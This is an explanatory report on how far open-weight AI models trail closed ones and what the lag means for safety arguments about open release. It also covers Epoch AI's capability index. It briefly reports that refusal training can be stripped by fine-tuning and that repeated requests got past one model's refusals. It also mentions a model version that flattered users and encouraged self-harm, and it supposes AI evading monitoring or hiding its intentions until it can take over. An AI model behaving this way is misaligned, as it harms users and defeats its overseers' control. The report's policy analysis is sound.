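# The capability gap between open-weight and closed AI models, and what it means for AI safety groups' positions on open release

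## What are open-weight models, and why do safety groups care how far behind they are?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users reach it only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), so the developer can watch how they use it, block some requests and withdraw the model. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

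The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date. Closed models have generally set it, and open-weight models have reached the same level some months later. This lag matters to organisations that work on preventing severe harm from AI. Some people in those organisations have tolerated open release partly because they reasoned that a dangerous ability would appear first in a closed model, and the lag would then give society some time to prepare.

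### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts what text comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions improve. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials on a machine. Kimi K3, a large model, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

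Finding good values for all those numbers is the expensive part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are just files, which people can copy like any others. Whoever downloads them gets the result of the training without paying for it, and needs only the hardware to run the model.

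People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four labels. "Weights available" means the weights are free but the licence restricts their use, for instance by barring commercial use. "Open weights" means the licence has no such restrictions. "Open source" also requires the training code and the training data, with a detailed description of any data the developer cannot share. The top label, "open source with open data", requires all the data. When the analyst firm RedMonk applied these labels to 40 downloadable models, half fell under "weights available", half under "open weights", and none qualified as open source. The Drop Times' *Editor's Pick* describes a fuller release, K2 Horizon, a family of six models that the Institute of Foundation Models published with weights, code, and either the training data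 or a detailed account of how it was constructed.

A model's licence matters little for safety because a malicious user can ignore it, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out. The term "open-weight" therefore covers every model whose weights the public can download, whatever its licence.

### What a developer gives up

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.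 A hosting site can remove a model, which deters casual users, but it cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded. Even weights given to a limited group can become public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had leaked them online, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recounts.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Developers of closed models add filters that screen requests and answers, but these are separate programs that someone running a downloaded model can leave out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a modest number of examples (fine-tuning) can undo that. The explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* says this is because refusal training changes how a model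 responds but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. One person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result, so others don't need the skill to do it themselves. In May 2026, the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one such technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public.

A more durable approach is to keep hazardous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this filtering resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences that developers added after training. Casper and colleagues found it more promising for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. Whether it works for skills such as hacking remained an open question, because the harmful and useful knowledge are nearly the same.

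Developers also cannot monitor or cut off use of an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Anthropic, by contrast, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut accounts, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes in summarising an article from MIT Technology Review. Cloud companies that host open-weight models for customers know which models they are serving, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them, but a determined user can avoid such hosts.

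Closed models aren't secure either. People get around their refusals with clever phrasing, and Michigan Public reports that users have planned mass violence with popular closed chatbots. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Those requirements don't stop a state or a large criminal organisation.

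### Why people want open weights anyway

Safety groups care partly because some safety research depends on open weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside a model, need its weights, which an API doesn't provide. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with enabling independent safety research on a system near the frontier. Open weights also remain available after release. Companies regularly retire closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that this leaves other scientists unable to repeat published experiments.

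Open weights can also increase competition, because a small firm, a university or a hospital can build on a model it could not afford to train. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that open weights bring more participants into AI research and reduce a few large developers' control of the market. Kapoor and colleagues doubt, however, that open models do much to reduce concentration among computer chip makers.

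Users also gain control over their data, which can stay on their own premises, and over how long they can keep using the model. Losing access became a practical concern in 2026, when a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Developers who had built products on Fable 5 told The Information that they felt burned by the experience, and interest in open models rose.

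The broadest argument for open models is that they could help prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest case for them, according to Newsroom America's summary. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but still objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier.

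Companies have commercial interests in this debate. In July 2026, 35 companies signed an open letter warning Washington against over-restricting open models. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* describes how Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted the letter. Nvidia sells the chips that people run such models on, but developers of closed models would lose customers to free competitors.

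### Marginal risk

Suppose a hardware shop starts selling bolt cutters. If four other shops in town already sell them, the new supply adds almost nothing to bicycle theft, however useful bolt cutters are to thieves. If nobody in town could buy them before, it may add a good deal, depending on how good the locks are.

Marginal risk is the risk a release creates beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing it. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of that risk exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then asks what an open model adds, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the answer rests on. An open-weight model that supplies biological facts available on Wikipedia adds little risk by this test. In early 2024, Kapoor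 and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Models have since become far better at finding software flaws, so the first judgment reflects the models of that time.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was by then a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. That judgment depends on the baseline. An open release may add little risk compared with last month's open models but much more compared with a closed model, whose developer can keep track of who uses it. Bengio and colleagues also stress in the 2026 edition that a series of releases can each add an acceptably small risk and together raise the total substantially.

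### Misuse, loss of control and concentrated power

Kapoor and colleagues limited their framework to deliberate misuse and, in a footnote, set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. This excludes much of what worries safety groups, whose members are often talking about different dangers when they argue over openness.

Misuse means using AI to do harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a pathogen. It is harder to stop with open-weight models because their release is permanent, their safeguards can be removed and their use is unobserved. Most of the case against open weights is based on this risk.

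Loss of control means AI systems acting against human interests in ways people cannot correct. It needs no malicious user, and the effect of openness on it is much less clear. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This lack of evidence does not show that open release is no worse, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the document jointly with Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives their position some support by treating loss of control separately from open-weight misuse and tying it to developers who hand the oversight of AI to other AI systems inside their own companies. However, Bengio and colleagues observe that anyone who builds on an open-weight model inherits its flaws,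 possibly including an ability to evade monitoring, and that the original developer cannot make them install a fix.

People worried about concentration of power fear that whoever controls the best AI will gain too much influence over everyone else. They see closed models as the source of the danger, and open release is a proposed remedy. They may welcome a short lag between closed and open models because it gives more people access to AI that is nearly as good as the best. People worried about misuse fear a short lag for the same reason.

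After the White House ordered a review of open models in October 2023, researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that when evidence is uncertain, people emphasize the benefits or risks tied to the issue they already care about most. They added that people with the same priority can still disagree. For example, one person who cares most about safety may want outsiders to inspect the weights, while another may want to keep the weights away from criminals.

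### The crux, and two ways of being behind

Only some disagreements of this kind depend on facts, and the term "crux" helps identify which ones do. *Crux*, an entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a crux for a belief as another belief that, if you changed your mind about it, would change your mind a lot about the first. For example, if you think it is raining because water is falling on your head, discovering a garden sprinkler should make you doubt that it is raining.

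The dispute over open release may depend largely on whether open-weight models still trail closed ones by long enough for people to prepare for a new danger before it spreads. If that lag is shrinking, people who tolerate open release because of it have reason to reconsider. Those who favour openness to spread power, or who oppose it because a release can't be undone, may have no such reason.

"How far behind" can refer to a lag in time or a gap in scores. The lag is how long it takes an open-weight model to reach a level of capability after a closed model first reaches it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same date. In the invented timeline below, open-weight models always match closed ones six months later.

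| Date | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, year 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 6 months |
| January, year 2 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 6 months |
| July, year 2 | 140 | 120 | 20 | 6 months |
| January, year 3 | 160 | 140 | 20 | 6 months |
| July, year 3 | 160 | 160 | 0 | 6 months |

In the middle of year 2, closed models start improving faster, and the score gap doubles. A year later, they have made no progress for six months, and the gap disappears. Judging by scores, open models would seem to have fallen behind and then caught up, but defenders would have had six months' notice of each new level of capability throughout.

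Published estimates give the gap either in scores or in months. An OECD paper found that open models achieve about 90 per cent of closed models' performance at launch, a score gap, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin, and the research group Epoch AI also publishes its estimates in months. A hospital that must repair its software before attackers get a new tool needs the figure in months, and converting a score gap to months requires knowing how fast frontier models were improving.

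## Why would a lag make open release tolerable?

People who tolerate open release because open-weight models lag behind closed ones may do so for any of four reasons. The lag may give warning of a new danger, give defenders time to prepare, or leave defenders with better AI than attackers have. It may also mean that an open release adds little to what people can already do. These reasons depend on different facts, so a lag that is too short for one may be long enough for another.

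### Closed models as early warning

If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, and someone finds it and tells people who can act, society learns of the danger before anyone can download a model with that ability.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why new abilities should appear first in the models of the biggest spenders. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing. Hardware (*H*) turns the money into a number of operations, and training algorithms (*A*) turn the operations into performance (*p*):

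*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect), so the developer with the largest budget can stay ahead, and everyone else reaches the same abilities later.

The cost of matching an existing AI model can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. If both rates applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, the top of the reported range for GPT-4, matching it would cost about $28 million after one year and $8 million after two.

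In the basic version of this model, people can use only the AI they train themselves, so an individual might wait many years for an ability that a large company has today. Open release removes most of that wait, because the individual gets the weights as soon as one well-funded follower matches the closed model and publishes them. The warning therefore lasts only as long as the fastest such follower takes to catch up and release its model.

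Some dangers may never appear in a large closed model first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3 did in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. A group with a modest budget could train and publish one.

A warning also requires someone to test for the danger. Pilz and colleagues point out that without rigorous tests, a developer may discover some of its model's dangerous abilities only after the public has access. They want governments to require such tests and to set up ways for leading developers to share what they learn. Some companies do test their models, and the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), welcomes trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons.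 By then, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner thought this was enough warning, and that work on defences should start.

### Time to prepare

Toner was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep AI capable of mass harm away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards. She shares their fear of AI-assisted attacks but thinks indefinite restriction would fail, because any particular harmful ability gets cheaper once someone has developed it. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land.

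Toner would rather use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences, since people then know what attackers will soon be able to do. If people can put those defences in place before the ability becomes widely available, its release should do much less harm.

The buffer can be longer than the lag. Toner says it begins when people can clearly forecast an ability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasting therefore makes the buffer start earlier, and delaying open releases makes it end later. This is why she values the existing delay of months or years between closed models and their open equivalents.

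Much of the preparation doesn't require AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by making staff contact details harder to find. It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in takes less of value. On a larger scale, Toner suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure, checking orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these suggestions as sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

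The lag helps some defenders more than others. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. A small hospital without that access gets advance warning but can't use those models to prepare. Pilz and colleagues add that AI companies may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and that a security tool may need legal permission to work inside sensitive networks. Arranging the money and permission takes up some of the preparation time.

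Toner does not claim that the buffer will be long enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she thinks our chances are poor. She also worries that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which might leave defenders with no buffer.

### Six months against three defences

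Suppose the lag is six months, or 182 days, and defenders start work on the day the closed model appears.

Patching software is the quickest of the three defences. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully. That leaves 139 days of the lag for someone to find the flaw with the closed model and write the patch. However, the roughly 13,000 organisations in the study fully patched only 26 per cent of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers exploit. The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that were patched.

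Hospitals also own equipment that patches can't adequately protect. Subcommittee chairman Gary Palmer said at a 2025 hearing in the US Congress that medical hardware can last 10 to 30 years, while its software becomes obsolete much sooner (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats*, 2025). Many hospitals keep old devices because replacing them is expensive and hard to organise. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), summarising the hearing, gives 10 to 15 years for the devices and three to five for the software. On those figures, a device could be in use without support for five to twelve years. A hospital that replaces its devices evenly as they wear out will replace 5 per cent of them in six months if they last 10 years, and under 2 per cent if they last 30. More money would speed this up, but there are a lot of devices to replace, since the United States has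 over 6,000 hospitals with an average of 10 to 15 connected devices per bed.

The best evidence on how long vaccines take comes from COVID-19. CEPI (2022), an international body that funds vaccine development, found that the vaccines it examined took between 326 and 706 days from the release of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* sets a target for future pandemics of 100 days until a vaccine is ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture. Neither figure includes distribution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls defence against pandemic-level viruses a "multi-year operational task in the best case".

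| Defence | Time needed | Result with a 182-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a known software flaw | 43 days (median) | 139 days to spare |
| Replace hospital devices as they wear out | 10 to 30 years | 2 to 5 per cent replaced |
| Develop a vaccine, at COVID-19 speeds | 326 to 706 days, before wide distribution | 144 to 524 days late |
| Develop a vaccine, at CEPI's target speed | 100 days, before large-scale manufacture and distribution | 82 days left for both |

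The vaccine figures overstate how much the lag would help. Developers need a virus's genetic sequence before they can design a vaccine against it, and after a deliberate attack with a new virus they would probably get the sequence only once people had fallen ill. Even if they learned during the lag that a closed model can help someone make a dangerous virus, they wouldn't know which virus to prepare for. For more general preparation, Toner suggests work on a universal flu vaccine and on infrastructure that can expand vaccine production quickly.

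Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index. Four months (about 122 days) would still be long enough to patch a known flaw, but still too short to replace old hospital devices or to develop a vaccine as quickly as the fastest COVID-19 vaccine. Shortening the lag from six months to four changes the result only for defences that take between four and six months, although it leaves less room for delay in faster ones.

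### Stronger AI on the defenders' side

Defenders may not need to finish preparing before the open model arrives if they still have better AI than the attackers. The blogger Scott Alexander applies this idea to loss of control in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He says the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones for several years, and he assumes this lead will probably continue.

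Nobody yet knows how to align AI, meaning how to make it reliably do what people want. Alexander argues that while this remains true, companies don't have closed models under control either, so open-weight models aren't making a safe situation dangerous. If companies learn to align their models while open-weight ones remain dangerous, the closed models will have six months to warn people, prepare and plan. He expects the balance between attack and defence to favour the closed models even after that.

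Alexander is confident in the lead partly because he has changed his mind about how AI works. In 2016, he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with a model become a frontier laboratory. He now thinks that someone who downloads a model can use it but cannot improve on it.

Containment depends more on how far closed models outscore open ones than on how many months ahead they are, because a six-month lead makes little difference once closed models stop improving. Pilz and colleagues expect a leader's advantage to shrink as AI approaches the limit of what is useful for a task, although a rich company could still run many more copies of its model than an attacker could.

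In some fields, having a better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable model of proteins could easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model. Toner thinks that frontier AI can defend against older models "to some extent in some cases" and treats this as one part of using the buffer. She also limits her argument about buffers to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to more powerful tools in the wrong hands but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. Alexander relies on the lag to address the risk from such machines, which Toner's argument leaves out.

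Alexander's argument also leaves out a likely third possibility, in which companies align their models well enough to sell them but not well enough to trust them with defending everyone else. Pilz and colleagues note that AI which is hard to control is also hard to use for defence, and that developers who put safety ahead of progress may lose some of their lead. Making closed models trustworthy could therefore shorten the six months in which they are supposed to help.

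### Waiting for the first disaster

On misuse, Alexander relies on how he expects governments to behave. He is neutral about open-weight AI. He doubts that it can last in the long term, but he would rather let that become clear than spend political influence on an immediate ban. He also likes that it gives users AI that belongs to them and doesn't depend on a company's rules. He writes that most AI safety organisations have also stayed quietly neutral.

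Alexander thinks governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after one happens, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during COVID-19. Campaigning for early action therefore takes a lot of effort, and he would save it for dangers whose first sign would come too late. He includes AI takeover among these, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, but not hacking. Criminals with open-weight models might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects that either people defending themselves with AI will prevent it or governments will ban the models afterwards.

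Bioterrorism frightens him more, but he takes some comfort from Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents, in which the median attack by a non-state group killed nobody. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects that someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax will kill two, and that the government will then panic and ban everything.

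Alexander himself raises the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that there may be no attacks between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The first sign of the danger would then be a catastrophe. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking will get governments' attention even if bioterrorism stays rare.

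This reply is weak for open-weight models, because a government that bans them after a small attack can stop later releases but can't recall the copies people already have. So Alexander's plan works only if the small attack comes before anyone releases an open model that could help with a large one. Hacking may also be a poor substitute for a biological warning, since a government may respond with rules that cover only hacking.

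### A release that adds little

The remaining argument is that publishing a new model's weights should add little risk if people can already use a closed model that can do everything the new one can. This argument doesn't depend on anyone building a defence. It is the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues. Tse and colleagues apply it by basing precautions on how capable a model is relative to the closed frontier. They recommend simplified evaluation and self-governance for models well behind the frontier, standardised evaluation for models level with it, and the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for models ahead of it.

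The argument fails if the closed model has working safeguards and the open one has none. Suppose a closed model can explain how to make a virus spread more easily, but its developer blocks nearly all requests for that information and closes the accounts of people who persist. Six months later, an equally capable open-weight model provides the information to anyone who has removed its refusals. The open model is six months behind in capability, but it is the first model most attackers can use for this purpose.

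Safeguards do differ this much in some cases. Alexander describes how readily Anthropic's Claude Fable balked at biology questions, though he says it now handles them somewhat more gracefully. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past this. The argument regains some force where attackers can also easily get around a closed model's safeguards, because an open release then adds less to what they can already do.

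Tse and colleagues say an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that developers should judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. This conflicts with their lighter treatment of models well behind the frontier. As long as the best closed models are harmless, a model some way behind them will usually be harmless too. But once closed models are dangerous enough to need safeguards, an open-weight model can be well behind them and still exceed the lower threshold for open weights. Some people would therefore drop the comparison with closed models and set an absolute capability threshold.

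Comparing a new open-weight model with existing ones avoids the difference in safeguards between open and closed models. If an equally capable model is already available for download, another one adds little risk. Small increases can still accumulate, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the total risk has changed what they should release.

A shorter lag weakens the argument that there is time to prepare, but not this one. The comparison works equally well with a closed model released last week or six months ago, provided the same people can get the same help from it.

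## How does Epoch AI measure the lag, and what has it found?

Epoch AI has published three estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general capability. It put the lag at about a year in November 2024, three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch changed its method after the first estimate, and the change probably accounts for much of the apparent fall from a year to three months.

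### The three estimates

Time reported Epoch AI's first estimate of the lag. Ben Cottier, who led the research, said that the best open model matched closed models "with a lag of about one year". The main example was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, about 16 months after the first version of GPT-4, the model it matched, came out in March 2023.

In February 2025, Epoch AI compared models on two individual tests. OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 29 points on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. These results measure the gap in scores but not how far behind in time downloadable models are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) also point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) saturate within years or even months.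 A saturated benchmark can't tell good models apart because they all get nearly full marks.

Epoch's answer was to combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it based both later estimates on this index.

| Published | Period covered | How Epoch averaged | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Models up to late 2024 | Before the ECI | About 12 months | None on the ECI |
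| October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | Over score levels | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points (0 to 14) |
| May 2026 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Over days | 4 months | 8 points (7 to 11) |

The brackets give 90 per cent confidence intervals. Epoch's headline for October 2025 says three months, although its more exact figure is 3.5.

### How the index works

The ECI borrows from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Half marks on a hard exam may be better than 90 per cent on an easy one. If enough students have sat both exams, their results show which is harder and by how much. Epoch treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the exams.

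Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI score), and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The formula gives a score of 50 per cent when the two are equal, more when *C* is higher and less when *D* is higher. The slope, *α*, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty.

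For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, which multiplied by the slope gives 0.97. The formula converts this to an expected score of 72 per cent. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skills, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59 per cent. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML.

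Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope by finding the values that best fit all the benchmark scores, because it can't observe any of them directly. Ho and colleagues did this by least squares, which minimises the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The published ECI is the average of that range, with a 90 per cent interval around it. By late 2026, the index drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

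Epoch doesn't give the program information about when a model came out, who made it, how much computing went into it or whether its weights are open, so the lag isn't an assumption of the index. Before running the program, Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing earns zero, and where it has tested a model at several settings, it keeps the best result. It also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 per cent, so a new model can go without an ECI for some time.

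Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to those two. It has to choose these reference points because the scores alone don't determine the scale. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. An ECI of 150 means nothing by itself, but Epoch intends ten points to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

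Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. They chose one for simplicity, then checked whether the results were useful. Their capability scores closely tracked a separate measure, the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person (the *R*² was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). However, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images. So the lag in a particular skill can differ from the general one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which lists its work on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven months for hacking.

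### From scores to months

On a graph of ECI scores over time, one line steps up whenever a new model beats every earlier one. A second line steps up whenever an open-weight model beats every earlier open-weight model. The vertical distance between the lines is the score gap, and the horizontal distance is the lag.

For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at each score level both had reached, and averaged the results. For the May 2026 estimate, it calculated a lag for each day in the period. It took the best open-weight model available that day, found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better, and counted the days since then.

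The size of the lag depends heavily on what Epoch counts as catching up. To estimate the uncertainty in its scores, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index from each one. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, even if it was behind in all the others. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher published score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

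The October estimate also counted statistical ties as catching up. This rule makes the lag look shorter when the data are poor, because noisier scores produce more ties.

The score gap provides a rough check on the lag estimates. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap of May 2026 equals about seven months, closer to the stricter estimate of six months than to the headline estimate of four. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, a rate at which 8 points would have taken 16 months.

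Six months is probably the better estimate of how far behind open-weight models were. The four-month estimate is still useful to someone planning defences, who may want to know how soon an open-weight model could plausibly have caught up.

### An example: Kimi K2.6

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its score of 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3) was the highest of any open-weight model in Epoch's May data. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap of 7.8 points was close to the average for the period.

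Kimi K2.6's lag runs from the release of the first closed model to score at least 151.6. That was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. GPT-5, from August, had scored 150.0, and GPT-5.1, from 13 November, had scored 149.7. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of five months.

Repeating the search with the two ends of Kimi K2.6's interval gives very different answers:

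| Score assumed for Kimi K2.6 | First closed model to reach it | Release date | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148.4 (low end) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 151.6 (published score) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 November 2025 | 5 months |
| 159.3 (high end) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 23 April 2026 | None: Kimi K2.6 came first by three days |

The low end could be further behind. OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, scored 148.75 in another published version of Epoch AI's index. Counting it would extend the lag to about ten months.

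The true uncertainty is smaller than this range suggests, because the table varies only Kimi K2.6's score, whereas the errors in different models' scores seem to be correlated. Kimi K2.6's interval extends about 3 points down and nearly 8 points up, and GPT-5.5 Pro's has much the same shape, from 155.8 to 167.5. If Kimi K2.6's true score were 159, the closed models' true scores would probably be higher than estimated too. Errors shared in this way can make every score wrong and still leave the ranking right. Epoch allows for this by comparing the two models within each recalculation.

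Even so, Epoch's rule on ties could shorten the lag considerably. GPT-5.2 Pro, which led the index from December 2025 until early February 2026, scored 2.6 points more than Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 beat it in just 5 per cent of the recalculations, Epoch would put the lag on the day Kimi K2.6 was released at about two and a half months instead of five.

The lag also grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model is released. Kimi K2.6 was still the best open-weight model when Epoch's study period ended on 28 May, and by then, going by published scores, it was more than six months behind the best closed models.

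### Why "from twelve months to three" is not a trend

The 2024 and 2025 estimates can give very different lags for the same model, so comparing them doesn't show that the lag fell from twelve months to three. In the 2024 report, Llama 3.1 405B was an example of a long lag, because it matched GPT-4 after 16 months. In the October 2025 data, it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, which Anthropic had released 33 days earlier.

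Both findings can be right. By July 2024, GPT-4 was no longer the frontier, and Llama 3.1 405B had passed it. The 16 months are how long Meta took to produce a model at least as good as GPT-4. Meta's lag behind the best closed model when it released Llama was 33 days, if Llama's score of 128.1 counts as a tie with Claude's 130.0. Even without the tie, Llama was close behind. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then ten weeks old, scored only slightly higher, at 128.4.

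The two estimates also cover much of the same period. The October 2025 figure is an average that starts in January 2023, so it includes nearly two years of models that were already out when Epoch reported a lag of about a year. If the lag had been twelve months throughout the first 22 of those 34 months, an average of 3.5 months would require open-weight models to have led closed ones by about twelve months for the remaining year, which they did not. This calculation is rough, because Epoch averaged over score levels rather than months, but the result is far enough from reality to show that the two methods give different lags for the same years.

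The lag may well have shrunk between 2023 and 2025. Measuring the change would require applying the same method to separate periods, not averaging over the whole time.

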